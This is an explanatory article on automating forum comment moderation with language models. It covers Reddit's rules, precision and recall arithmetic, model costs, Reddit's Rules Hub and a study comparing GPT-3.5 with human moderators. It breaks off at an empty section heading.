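# Automated moderation of online forum comments with language models: what it can and cannot enforce

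## How comment moderation is automated and how its mistakes are counted

Comment moderation means deciding which comments stay on a discussion site and what happens to the rest. One person can moderate a small forum by reading everything, but large forums have long had too many comments for that, so their owners handed part of the reading to software. They first used spam filters and lists of forbidden words, and later programs that learn from examples. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, traces the wider use of artificial intelligence in moderation to 2017, when Facebook described how it found and removed extremist posts, and to the 2020 pandemic, when platforms suddenly had fewer human moderators and many more people posting. The heavier reliance on AI that began as an emergency measure then became normal practice.

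Large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text, have since widened what moderation software can attempt. A forum can give an LLM a comment and a rule in plain English, and the LLM will answer whether the comment breaks the rule. Older software needed somebody to turn the rule into a word list or thousands of labelled examples first. LLMs also write comments, and many forums now restrict LLM-written comments. These restrictions are hard to enforce because a comment's wording often does not show whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

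### Who moderates, and what the rules ask

Researchers have studied rules most closely on Reddit, which is divided into many communities ("subreddits"), each with its own topic and volunteer moderators. *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) describes three layers of rules there. The first is the company's user agreement and content policy, which apply across the site. Staff can enforce them against whole communities, and in June 2015 they closed five for harassment. The second is Reddiquette, a list of good manners written by users. The third is each community's own rules, which its moderators write and enforce by removing posts and banning people.

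Volunteers do much of this work on Reddit, in Facebook groups, and on Discord and Twitch. *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need* (Cao, Domingo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that Reddit's volunteers together put in at least 466 hours a day, worth about $3.4 million a year. A volunteer also wrote AutoModerator (Automod), the site's main moderation software, which acts on keywords, patterns and account properties that moderators specify. Reddit later took it over. Discourse (2026), a maker of forum software, published figures for its own support forum, a smaller site. In 2025, users flagged content there 2,216 times and automation did so 1,648 times. The forum deleted 1,507 posts and hid 1,289 that year. Discourse did not publish which flags led to which deletions, so outsiders cannot work out how often the automation was right.

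Reddit communities set many kinds of rules. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities, which account for about two-thirds of all activity on Reddit, and tracked them from April 2018 to December 2023. Fiesler and colleagues had earlier sorted 3,789 rules by hand from a random sample of 1,000 communities, of which 523 had rules. The two teams used different categories, so the table below groups both sets into five kinds of rule, with the shares from Leibmann and colleagues in the middle column and the older shares from Fiesler and colleagues on the right. One rule can count under several headings.

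| Kind of rule | Typical demand | Communities with such a rule, 2018–2023 | Communities with such a rule, 2016 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Be civil; no harassment or hate speech | 72% | 40% (manners), 24% (harassment), 20% (hate speech) |
| Relevance | Keep to the community's topic | 75%, in one category with quality | 39% |
| Quality | No spam, reposts or low-effort posts | 75%, in one category with relevance | 24% (spam), 15% (reposts), 13% (low quality) |
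| Format | Titles, tags, templates | 44% | 45% |
| Who or what wrote it | Approved or verified members only | 21% | no such category |

Neither scheme has a category for machine-written text. The nearest is Leibmann and colleagues' "user-related" category, which covers rules that treat users differently for identical content. A ban on machine-written comments fits that definition well, because the same sentence is allowed if a person wrote it and forbidden if a model did. Reading a comment is therefore not enough to determine whether it breaks the rule.

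Most rules are also specific to one community. Only 3% of the hand-sorted rules appeared word for word in more than one community, and one community, for example, requires every post to contain otters. Communities that share a rule may still interpret it differently. Cao and colleagues point out that r/Atheism forbids harassment but permits swearing, while r/AskHistorians, where people answer history questions to a scholarly standard, expects courtesy at all times.

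That paper also has the best single argument against treating moderation as abuse detection. Its researchers examined all 41 rules of three communities (the two just named and r/Movies) and found that simple pattern-matching could not enforce 37 of them. Only seven of those 37 concerned toxicity, the usual umbrella term for insults, hate and harassment. The other 30 were rules such as "no homework questions" or "no low-effort posts", and for 11 of those 30 the researchers found no publicly available model that came close to enforcing them. They did not measure how often people broke each rule, however, so a forum where nearly every removal is for insults could still have many rules about other things.

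### One comment, from judgement to appeal

Suppose a bicycle-repair forum has a rule against personal attacks. Somebody asks about a snapped chain, and a member replies, "People who can't fit a chain shouldn't be allowed near a road."

The comment first goes to a judge, the program that produces the verdict. Some judges return a score, such as 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the comment is more likely to break the rule. Others return a plain answer, such as "yes, this is a personal attack."

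The software acts on a comment when its score is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 catches the chain comment, but a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. Moderators choose the threshold, and they can set several so that middling scores get a mild response and near-certain cases get a harsh one. If a judge only answers yes or no, its threshold is implicit in its instructions. Telling it to flag "only clear attacks" raises the threshold, but moderators can't know by how much without testing.

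When a comment is judged to break a rule, the software may warn the writer before the comment appears and let them reword it or post it anyway. It may also publish the comment and put a copy in the moderation queue, the list of flagged comments that wait for a human decision. A stricter forum hides the comment until a moderator has looked at it, and the strictest removes it outright. A wrong verdict briefly annoys the chain expert if the software only issues a warning, but they lose their comment if it removes comments outright, so a system accurate enough to issue warnings may be far too inaccurate to delete comments. Reddit's Rules Hub, a newer tool that uses LLMs to judge whether a post goes against the intent of a community's rule, lets moderators choose between flagging and removal (Android Authority, 2026).

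The last step is the appeal, in which the commenter asks a person to review the decision. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for EFF, argue that companies should automate removal only when they have sufficiently high confidence in its accuracy, and should give users a clear way to get help when it goes wrong. Besides being fairer to users, appeals are almost the only way a forum finds out about wrong removals when software removes comments without a moderator looking. They are still a poor sample of wrong removals, since they come only from people who noticed the removal and thought it worth the trouble to complain.

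### Four kinds of judge

The simplest automated method is a keyword filter. A moderator writes a rule, such as "send any comment containing 'idiot' to the queue", and the software applies it exactly. The filter costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can see why it flagged a comment. It works well for rules about format and about account properties such as age. It would miss the chain comment, which contains no rude word, and it would flag a member who writes "I felt like an idiot when I saw the missing link".

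A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using a word list. People label many thousands of comments as toxic or acceptable, for example, and the program learns which wordings go with each label and scores new comments accordingly. For years the standard classifier was Perspective, which Jigsaw, a unit within Google, released in 2017 and let others use free of charge. That June, according to OODA Loop, *The New York Times* announced that the tool would let it open comments on most of its articles by the end of the year. Jigsaw (2021) put the traffic at 500 million requests a day. A classifier of this type can score comments only on the qualities its labellers judged. Perspective could rate how toxic a comment was, but not whether it was off-topic or whether a particular community minded swearing. Forums also had no control over the model, so a threshold that suited a forum one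 year might not suit it after Jigsaw retrained the model.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company will keep the service running until 31 December 2026 but will not help users move to a replacement. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this sort.

A prompted model is a general LLM that receives the rules as written instructions, with no extra training for the task. Cao and colleagues tested a very simple version on r/AskHistorians. They told the model that it was a moderator's assistant, gave it the name and description of one rule, and asked whether the text broke that rule, yes or no. They used two models of the time, giving GPT-4 only the instructions and Llama-2 a few examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts as well. For nearly half of the 23 rules, both models caught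 fewer than 80% of the violations. For four rules, including the one on sources, both caught fewer than 60%, and moderators told the researchers that they also found these four hard.

Those models are three years old, and their scores are out of date. The result on civility may last longer. GPT-4 missed many breaches of that rule, and Llama-2, generally the weaker model, did much better when given examples. The researchers suspect that r/AskHistorians expects more politeness than other places do. If so, the instructions left out that stricter standard, and a more capable model given the same instructions would still have to guess how much politeness the forum expects.

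Developers fine-tune a model by training an existing one further on past cases, usually the comments that one community's moderators removed and approved. The model can pick up the moderators' unwritten habits, including bad ones, because it also learns from their inconsistent decisions. Fine-tuning requires a log of past decisions, and the model can go out of date when a rule changes, whereas a prompted model needs only an edited instruction. Leibmann and colleagues found that a community's set of rules stays unchanged for 378 days on average. The same study, which had to sort tens of thousands of rules into categories, found that GPT-4o did this better than a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. GPT-4o was prompted each time with six similar examples from a pool of 200. Sorting rules is a different task from judging comments, but the result suggests that a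 forum with only a few hundred labelled cases should start with a prompt.

### Counting the mistakes

Any system that judges comments can make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is an acceptable comment that the system flags or removes. A false negative is a rule-breaking comment that it lets through. The other terms describe rates based on these mistakes, which are easy to confuse because they have different denominators.

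If a forum receives 100,000 comments a day and 5% of them break a rule (the base rate), 5,000 comments are bad and 95,000 are acceptable. A system that catches 80% of the bad comments (its recall) flags 4,000 of them and misses 1,000, which are false negatives. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable comments (its false-positive rate), moderators have another 4,750 to review, for a total of 8,750. The system's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore only 46%, even though it flags most of the bad comments and few of the acceptable ones.

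Changing one number at a time shows what drives this.

| | Base rate 5%, false-positive rate 5% | Base rate 5%, false-positive rate 1% | Base rate 0.5%, false-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that break the rule | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Correct flags (recall 80%) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Wrong flags | 4,750 | 950 | 995 |
| Precision | 46% | 81% | 29% |

The last column describes exactly the same system as the middle one. The forum's members behave better, and the flags become mostly wrong. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

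precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a randomly chosen comment is bad, b/(1 − b), multiplied by the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, r/f. If 5% of comments are bad, the starting odds are 1 to 19. A system with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate multiplies them by 16, giving 16 to 19, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. For nine in ten flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.47%. If only 0.5% of comments are bad, it must fall to about 0.045%, or one wrong flag in some 2,200 acceptable comments.

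Checking each rule separately makes this worse. Violations are spread across the rules, so each check has a lower base rate, while the false positives from all the checks add up. Communities with rules had about seven on average in the sample that Fiesler and colleagues sorted by hand. Seven checks with a 1% false-positive rate each would together wrongly flag 6.8% of acceptable comments if their mistakes were independent.

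Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless when few comments break the rules, though it is the measure people tend to use first. The system in the first column gets 94.25% of its verdicts right, while a program that never flags anything would get 95%.

Researchers often report AUROC instead. It is the probability that a system scores a random rule-breaking comment above a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate, it is a fair way to compare two judges on the same comments, but it is a bad way to decide whether to switch one on. If the scores of good and bad comments each follow a bell curve of the same width, then 80% recall at a 5% false-positive rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96. That score looks good, but when few comments break the rules, more than half of the system's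 flags can be wrong. The same caution applies to AI-text detectors, which estimate from the wording alone whether a machine wrote a text.

In the bell-curve picture, tightening this system's threshold to a 1% false-positive rate lowers its recall from 80% to about 56%. Precision rises to roughly 75%, but the number of bad comments that get through rises from 1,000 to 2,200 a day. Reaching the 81% precision in the table's middle column while still catching 80% of violations requires a more accurate classifier, because no threshold on this one achieves both.

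The share of rule-breaking posts in a test also affects its results. Cao and colleagues' r/AskHistorians test had more than two hundred posts that broke some rule and only 21 that broke none. Recall from such a test transfers reasonably well to a live forum if the rule-breaking posts are typical, but precision does not, because acceptable posts vastly outnumber the others on a live forum.

Companies' own figures need the same care. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told US senators that AI had flagged, before any human saw it, 99% of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content the company removed. This figure compares software with users as a source of removals, so it measures neither recall nor precision. It would stay at 99% if the company missed half of all such posts, or if half the removals were mistakes. A leaked figure from the same company is ambiguous. According to EFF, its terrorism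 filters "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This could be a false-positive rate, meaning that the filters deleted about three-quarters of all nonviolent Arabic posts, or it could mean that 77% of the deletions were wrong, which makes the precision 23%. The second reading seems far likelier, since the first would have removed most Arabic posts from the site.

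Precision is easy to measure because moderators can mark each flag in the queue as right or wrong while they work. Recall is harder because the false negatives are among the comments nobody flagged. In the first example, 1,000 of the 91,250 unflagged comments are bad, about 1.1%, so a moderator who reads a random thousand should expect to find about eleven. They could easily find seven or fifteen by chance, and the estimate of recall would change accordingly. Forums that count only user reports miss the violations that didn't annoy anyone enough to report them.

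### What it costs to have a model read everything

Until recently, price was a good reason not to have a language model read every comment, but it is a weaker one now. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Willison (2026) recorded in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* that in November 2026 three small models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember, each cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* and OpenAI's price list give the same rates for each company's model.

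This estimate assumes that the forum's rules and instructions take 2,000 tokens, the comment and the one it replies to take 200, and the answer takes 20. These are guesses, and a forum with long rules would need to scale them. One comment then costs $0.00023, so a forum with 100,000 comments a day would pay $23 a day, or about $8,400 a year. Most of that pays for sending the same rules with every comment, and providers discount repeated input steeply. At Luna's cached rate of $0.01 per million tokens, the bill falls to about $5 a day. Reddit's users added a billion posts and comments in one quarter, according to CX Today's *Reddit Believes Human Conversation Wins in the AI Era*. On the same assumptions, reading all of them would cost $230,000 without the discount and $50,000 with it.

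Many models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it as output, so 500 tokens of reasoning per comment would raise the discounted cost from $5 a day to $30. The strongest models cost 80 times as much. GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, would cost the example forum $1,840 a day, or $320 with its own discount for repeated input.

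Moderators' time is still the larger expense. At 20 seconds per flagged comment, reviewing the queue of 8,750 takes 49 hours of work a day. The estimate of volunteers' work on Reddit implies about $20 an hour, so that time is worth about $970 a day, compared with at most $23 for the cheap model that flagged the comments. If the stronger model cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, it would save moderators 21 hours of reading a day, worth about $420. That would cover the stronger model's cost at $320 a day, but not at $1,840.

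A cheaper arrangement is to have the small model read every comment and the strong model reread only the flagged ones, which adds about $160 a day even at full price. The strong model can then clear many of the 4,750 wrong flags before a moderator sees them. It cannot catch the 1,000 violations that the small model passed, because it never receives them.

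## Reddit's Rules Hub: a language model that applies each community's own rules

Reddit offers some communities a tool called Rules Hub, which uses a language model to apply rules the community wrote to posts and comments. Reddit announced a wider test of it on 5 August 2026. According to *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026), the tool judges whether a post or comment goes against the "intent" of a rule, which Automod cannot do.

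### What moderators control

Moderators still write the rules. For each rule, they choose whether Rules Hub enforces it and whether it sends a post or comment that breaks the rule to the moderation queue, filters it (hides it until a moderator has looked) or removes it. Before switching a rule on, moderators can run it on older posts to see what it would have caught. Afterwards, they can read a log of what Rules Hub did and why.

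The trial run is probably the most useful part of the design, because moderators see wrong verdicts before they affect any member. But it takes many posts to learn much from it. If a rule wrongly catches 1% of acceptable comments, a moderator who tests it on 100 acceptable comments has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no mistakes, and might conclude that the rule is safe to automate. With 300 comments, that chance falls to 5%. To be similarly confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.47%, the level that made nine in ten flags correct in the earlier example, moderators would need about 640 acceptable comments with no wrong flags. A busy community has that many in a day, but a new one may not have enough. Moderators also learn little about missed violations unless they read the posts that Rules Hub let through.

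More than 700 communities tried Rules Hub in the months before the announcement. That is under 1% of Reddit's communities, based on the figure of over 100,000 in The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). In August Reddit opened the tool to all newly created communities, including those created since 5 July. On 9 September, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's own announcements, Reddit began extending Rules Hub to communities with no Automod configuration and to moderators who had recently signed up for early access. It also improved the model so that Rules Hub could cover some rules it could not support before.

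In August, Reddit said it expected to roll out Rules Hub more widely later in 2026, but that the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Reddit did not mention Rules Hub in its October changelog, and Releasebot lists no further expansion up to early November. Based on Reddit's announcements, a large community that runs on Automod has Rules Hub only if its moderators joined the test or asked for early access.

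### "No low-effort replies" in Automod and in Rules Hub

Suppose the moderators of the bicycle-repair forum adopt the rule "no low-effort replies". To enforce it with Automod, they must turn it into something Automod can check, such as whether a reply has fewer than 25 characters. Rules Hub uses the rule as worded, and the moderators can explain its purpose: "Remove replies that would not help the person who asked. Short answers are fine if they answer the question."

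A user then writes that the thread on their derailleur hanger is stripped, and asks what size it is and whether they can recut it at home. The table compares the two tools on five invented replies. The right-hand column shows the verdicts a capable model should reach, not test results.

| Reply | Automod, with a 25-character minimum | A model given the rule and its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Following." | Removes it | Removes it |
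| "Following, following, following" | Allows it | Removes it |
| "M10 x 1, and yes." | Removes it | Allows it, if it can also see the question |
| "Ugh, same thing happened to me last year, bikes are such a pain, good luck!" | Allows it | Removes it |
| "Take it to a shop." | Removes it | Could go either way |

Automod gets the third reply badly wrong, since it is the best answer of the five. Moderators could add exceptions for numbers or the word "yes", but then "yes lol" would get through, and each exception would need another. Many of the rules that Cao and colleagues found too hard for pattern-matching have this problem.

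The last reply, "Take it to a shop," is harder to judge. It is lazy if the asker can do the job with a cheap tool, but responsible if a mistake could cause a crash. Until a moderator adds a sentence about it to the rule, a model's decision is only a guess at the forum's view. Writing that sentence takes less skill than writing an Automod pattern, but the moderators first have to agree on how to treat such replies. A vague rule can last for years because nobody has had to reach that agreement.

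Automod is better wherever a community wants an exact limit. With a 25-character minimum, members can know in advance whether a reply will pass, and the answer will be the same next month, though length is a poor measure of effort. A model may give different verdicts on two versions of the same thought. Its verdicts may also change when Reddit replaces or improves the model, as it did in September, so a rule that moderators tested in August may work differently in October. Automod can also act on facts about the account that don't appear in a comment's text, such as its age.

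### Reddit's earlier filters and suggestions

Reddit had been using language models in moderation for more than two years by then. In early 2024 it released an optional harassment filter, which holds back posts and comments likely to be harassment and marks them "potential harassment" in the moderation queue. Reddit trained the LLM behind it on moderators' actions and on content that its own tools and enforcement teams had removed. Moderators choose between a low setting, which catches less but makes fewer mistakes, and a high one, and can list up to 15 keywords for the filter to ignore.

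This filter applies one idea of harassment, learned from across the site, to every community that turns it on. Communities can adjust it slightly with the keyword list. A community like r/Atheism, which permits swearing, could exempt swear words, but a stricter community cannot tell the filter that it also objects to sneering at beginners. Rules Hub is designed to work from that sort of explanation.

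The Reputation Filter, also from 2024, identifies spam mainly by looking at the account. Reddit safety product team member enthusiastic-potato wrote in *Introducing the Reputation Filter, plus insights from our safety research* that it uses signals such as account verification and karma, the score an account earns from other users' votes. Moderators can set it to catch only the riskiest posts or a wider range, and the posts it catches go to the queue. It first covered only posts, and Reddit planned to add comments. Reddit recommended it as a more nuanced substitute for the limits on karma and account age that many communities had built in Automod.

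In March 2026 Reddit began suggesting reasons that moderators can send to an author once they have decided to remove something. Moderators can use, edit or ignore the suggestions. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the feature divided moderators. One of the top comments called it "AI crap I have to scroll past", and people who moderate on their phones objected most to the clutter. A bad suggestion wastes only a second or two of a moderator's time, so Reddit could release the feature to every community with saved removal reasons without much risk to members.

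The same batch of updates included a training queue, where new moderators practise on real examples from their own community and experienced moderators add explanations of difficult decisions. Those explanations could help Rules Hub more than its suggestions help moderators, because they record the unwritten standards that a model would otherwise have to infer. A community could copy them into its rules.

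### Warning authors before they post

Reddit's other recent approach, Post Guidance, aims to stop violations before they happen. It lets moderators set up checks that run while someone is writing a post. If the draft fails a check, the author sees a message from the moderators explaining the problem. Reddit released it to all communities in 2024, after more than 200 moderator teams had tried it, and planned a version for comments. Moderators had told the company that it was hard to teach people a community's rules, especially on phones, where users see less of a community's identity.

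In March 2026 Post Guidance began to detect links and compare them with the community's link rules. In May Reddit announced that moderators could tie a message to the flair (the category label) an author picks, and could treat top-level comments differently from replies. Stuff (2026) quotes the company as saying that thousands of moderators use Post and Comment Guidance. That figure indicates how popular the tool is with moderators, but it doesn't measure how often authors fix their drafts.

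Wrong verdicts do much less harm when they lead to warnings instead of removals. If the forum in the earlier example removed everything its software flagged, 4,750 people a day would lose an acceptable comment. If it showed a warning instead, each of them would spend perhaps ten seconds reading it and then post anyway. That is about 13 hours in total, spread over thousands of people, compared with 49 hours of work for moderators if they reviewed the queue themselves.

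Warnings also suit the many people who break rules because they have not read them. Someone who learns that the forum requires a photo of the broken part can add one in a minute, but if a moderator removes the post three hours later, the author has probably left. A forum that records its warnings can also distinguish people who did not know a rule from people who saw the warning and posted anyway. It could ask authors to explain why a rule does not apply, which would let them appeal before their post is removed.

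Warnings do little against people who want to break a rule. A spammer can keep rewording an advertisement until the warning disappears, and someone posting an insult can click through the warning and still reach their target. Too many wrong warnings will also teach honest members to ignore them, and a tool that is wrong more than half the time risks this. Warnings therefore suit rules that people break by accident, such as those on format, topic and links, while removal or filtering makes more sense for threats and spam.

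None of the three outcomes Reddit listed for Rules Hub is a warning to the author. Reddit intends communities to use Rules Hub alongside Post and Comment Guidance, but the new checks it described for Guidance in 2026 mostly concern links, flair and where a comment sits in a thread. Warnings on harder rules, such as "no low-effort replies", look like the best use of a model that is still unreliable, because members could consider its judgement and still decide for themselves.

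### Why karma and account-age thresholds stop newcomers

Many communities use Automod to remove all posts and comments from accounts that are too new or have too little karma. Reddit wants them to depend less on these limits. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that new users face "invisible barriers like account age and karma thresholds", along with unclear removals. The limits are usually kept in Automod's settings, where members cannot see them. Moderators have a reason to keep them hidden, since spammers could use a published threshold to work out how much karma to collect.

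Suppose the bicycle forum requires accounts to be at least 30 days old. One person joined this morning to ask about a chain. Another was banned last night for abusing members and has just opened a new account. Both accounts are less than a day old and have no karma, so no age or karma threshold can admit the first person and keep out the second.

Thresholds remain popular because they work rather well on average. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts in a day, 50 of them abusive, and new accounts write 40 of the abusive posts and 38 of the 950 acceptable ones. Blocking accounts less than 30 days old then catches 80% of the abuse and wrongly blocks only 4% of acceptable posts, and slightly more than half of the blocked posts are abusive. Many language models would do worse. But all the mistakes affect newcomers, who have every acceptable post blocked, so established members, including the moderators,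 never notice these mistakes.

Over time, account-age and karma limits can also keep out newcomers while letting determined spammers in. A spammer can open accounts in advance and let them age, or collect karma in communities with no threshold. A person with one question will not do that. Somebody who needs karma to post, but has to post to earn it, may just leave.

Reddit hopes a model can judge newcomers by what they write instead of by the age of their accounts. A newcomer's question about a bike chain would then pass on the first day, but an advertisement would not. That should work for the crudest abuse. It will not catch a banned member who returns and behaves politely for a week. It will also miss a paid promoter who writes "I've used this chain lube for years", because an honest cyclist could write the same sentence. Forums still need information about the account in these cases,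 which is why Reddit plans to combine Rules Hub with its safety filters and with separate site-wide checks for bots and spam. In its August announcement, Reddit described relying less on karma and account age as a goal to reach "over time", and it did not tell moderators to drop their thresholds.

### The moderators' objections

Moderators on r/modnews, where Reddit announces changes to their tools, were suspicious of the plan. In *Reddit mods*, a short newsletter item about the discussion, Scott quotes one of them as saying that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only 2 of their community's 8 rules. Another told the company to stop fixing things that were not broken. Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing Automod but confirmed that the company still aimed to move communities over.

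Two out of eight is one moderator's count for one community, and Scott does not say which two rules they were, so the count does not show how much of the moderation work Rules Hub could do there. The two rules might account for most removals if they covered civility and staying on topic, or almost none if they were rarely broken. Eight rules is about normal for a Reddit community, though, so the complaint cannot be explained by an unusually large number of rules.

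The other six may have failed because the model judged them too inaccurately. That would fit Reddit's September changelog, according to which better performance allowed Rules Hub to cover more rules, and some rules previously turned off might now come on. Better models should keep fixing that problem. But the six may instead have depended on facts that are not in the post. "One self-promotional link a week" requires the author's history, and "no reposts" requires a record of all earlier posts. Even a better model cannot apply either rule unless Reddit also supplies that information.

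Automod can be "load bearing" despite judging intent so poorly because much of what communities ask of it has little to do with intent. It checks things like titles, link addresses and account ages, predictably and with little computation. Reddit reported that moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in one reporting period, and that automated systems such as Automod and moderation apps handled 68.6% of those removals, or more than 55 million. A replacement that got 1% of those wrong would make over 550,000 mistaken removals per period.

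According to The Next Web, Reddit plans to replace Automod's enforcement tools and keep its other functions, but it has promised not to change any community's existing enforcement until it has tested and proven the replacements with moderators. The rollout order is consistent with that promise, since it starts with new communities and those without an Automod configuration, which have no existing setup to break. Success there would therefore be weak evidence that Rules Hub can take over in a community whose moderators have refined their Automod settings for ten years. A more useful test would be to run both tools side by side in such a community and have moderators examine the cases where the results differ.

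Moderators also distrust Reddit for reasons unrelated to the model. In 2023, its new charges for data access forced popular third-party apps to shut down and set off a protest across the site. Reddit is now closing the remaining public access, which is due to end completely in March 2027, so moderators who rely on home-made bots must move them to its developer platform. 9to5Mac's *Old Reddit a threat to AI data scraping, says platform* reports that Reddit will also move moderators' workflows off the site's old interface. Volunteers who have to rebuild their bots and workflows within a few months have good reason to be wary of a company that also wants to replace Automod.

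### The accuracy figures Reddit has published

Reddit's announcements and changelogs on Rules Hub from August to October don't include its false-positive rate, its recall, the number of appeals or the share of decisions that moderators reversed. Reddit probably has some of these numbers, because Rules Hub keeps logs and offers moderators "insights" into how their rules perform.

Reddit has published comparisons for its other tools, but not the underlying rates. In 2024 it said that moderators reversed the Reputation Filter's removals less often than those made by karma and account-age limits in Automod. This favours the filter, but moderators may leave some removals in place because they didn't check them carefully. The Next Web cites Wharton researchers who found that people accept AI outputs 80% of the time. If moderators behave similarly, a low reversal rate partly reflects their deference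 to the filter.

Reddit's most specific claim is about hate and violence, which its own systems police across the whole site. In July 2026 the company said that it had increased enforcement on such content by more than 200% and cut false positives by over 40%. The second figure could refer to the number of mistaken removals or to their share of all removals. Suppose Reddit used to remove 100 items, 10 of them acceptable, and now removes 300. If the number of mistakes fell by 40%, there are now 6. If the share fell by 40%, from 10% to 6%, there are now 18, more than before. Reddit put the claim under the heading "Higher Precision", which suggests the share. Either way, a sitewide ban on violent threats is much easier to learn than 100,000 communities' own rules, so moderators can infer almost nothing about Rules Hub from the figure.

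Appeals will not fill the gap soon. In October Reddit began testing automatic notices that tell authors when a moderator has removed their post without giving a reason. The test covers only posts removed by hand, not comments or posts removed by Automod. Until more authors get such notices, many will not know they have anything to appeal.

Moderators could test Rules Hub by sending everything it catches to the queue for a month and counting how often they agree with it. Researchers have compared a model's classifications with moderators' decisions in 95 Reddit communities, but they did not use Rules Hub.

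## An experiment with 95 Reddit communities: how often a model given the rules agrees with moderators

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, set up an automated moderator for each of 95 Reddit communities and measured how often it agreed with the human moderators. For each community, they sampled 500 comments from a collection that moderators had removed from popular communities in 2016 and 2017, plus 500 comments that had stayed up. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the community's description and its rules for comments, then showed it one comment at a time. They asked it whether it would remove the comment, which rules the comment broke, how serious the violation was from 1 to 5, and why.

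GPT-3.5 and the other models in that paper are long superseded, so their scores don't show what a current model can do. The experiment still shows where a model goes wrong when it has little besides the written rules. Later researchers ran similar tests on better models.

### What GPT-3.5 caught and missed

In the median community, GPT-3.5 agreed with the moderators on 63.7% of comments, compared with 50% for random guessing. Median precision was 83%, but median recall was 39.8%, so the model typically missed about three in five of the comments that moderators had removed.

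Agreement reached 81.5% in r/movies but was only 41.7% in r/AskHistorians and 38.5% in r/askscience, where moderators hold answers to expert standards. The r/askscience figure looks wrong, though. GPT-3.5's recall there was 11% and its precision 87%, which would give about 55% agreement if moderators had removed half the sampled comments. Agreement would be 38.5% only if they had removed roughly two-thirds. Either way, GPT-3.5 missed 89% of the violations in r/askscience, so it would be little help as a moderator there.

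Kumar and colleagues also counted how many rules GPT-3.5 cited at least once: 87% of those that forbid something, 77% of those that tell people what to do, and 71% of format rules. People may break prohibitions more often, so this difference isn't enough to support their suggestion that forums might word their rules as prohibitions. GPT-3.5's citations were wrong about equally often for all three kinds of rule (16% to 19% of the time).

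A similar test on posts gives a better idea of which rules a model fails to enforce. In *LLM-Mod* (2024), Kolla, Salunkhe and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 passed 92.3% of 600 acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of 144 rule-breaking ones. The researchers had written three-quarters of the rule-breaking posts themselves or with ChatGPT, and had left out violations that a keyword would give away. GPT-3.5 spotted a banned hypothetical question on r/AskHistorians if it had a "what if" structure, and a banned homework question on r/askscience if it mentioned an assignment. On r/changemyview, where members post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it, GPT-3.5 passed a post that gave a friend's view that running is the best exercise and then said the poster preferred weights. The poster didn't hold the view in the title, but no single word showed this.

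Some of the disagreement in the 95-community test comes from judging old moderation decisions by newer rules. Kumar and colleagues fetched the rules through Reddit's API, which returns only a community's current rules, but the decisions were six or seven years old. Leibmann and colleagues found that a set of rules stays unchanged for about a year on average, so many moderators had probably been enforcing different rules from the ones GPT-3.5 read.

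### The same moderators on live comments

A second test avoided that mismatch. In late 2023 the researchers collected new comments, checked a day later which ones moderators had removed, and sampled them at each community's real removal rate. Sixty-two communities had enough comments. Moderators removed 2% of comments on average, ranging from 0.2% in r/CFB, a college football community, to 15.7% in r/legaladvice. Average recall fell from 43% to 29%, and precision fell from 83% to 6.2%.

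Precision fell almost entirely because rule-breaking comments were rare. The published averages imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 9% of acceptable comments in both tests. With only 2% of comments breaking a rule, its precision would have been about 9% even if its recall had not changed.

Kumar and colleagues argue that precision is a poor measure on Reddit because moderators never see many of the comments that break rules. They cite a test of Crossmod, an earlier system that flagged comments for review, in which moderators said they would have removed 95% of the flagged comments that had stayed up. Two raters also reviewed GPT-3.5's errors on the balanced sample from r/worldnews and judged that the model was right in 48% of its false positives, including a crude insult that moderators had left up. If that share held in the live test, about half of GPT-3.5's flags would have been right.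 But the 48% comes from one community, and the raters were not its moderators.

The raters attributed most of the remaining errors to missing context, so the researchers reran 4,131 errors on replies with the parent comment (the one being replied to) included. This corrected 35% of them, including 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the false negatives. Because the researchers reran only the errors, these results don't show how many correct verdicts would have become wrong with the parent comment included. Any change to a prompt flips some verdicts, and flipping a wrong verdict always corrects it.

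### The toxicity test

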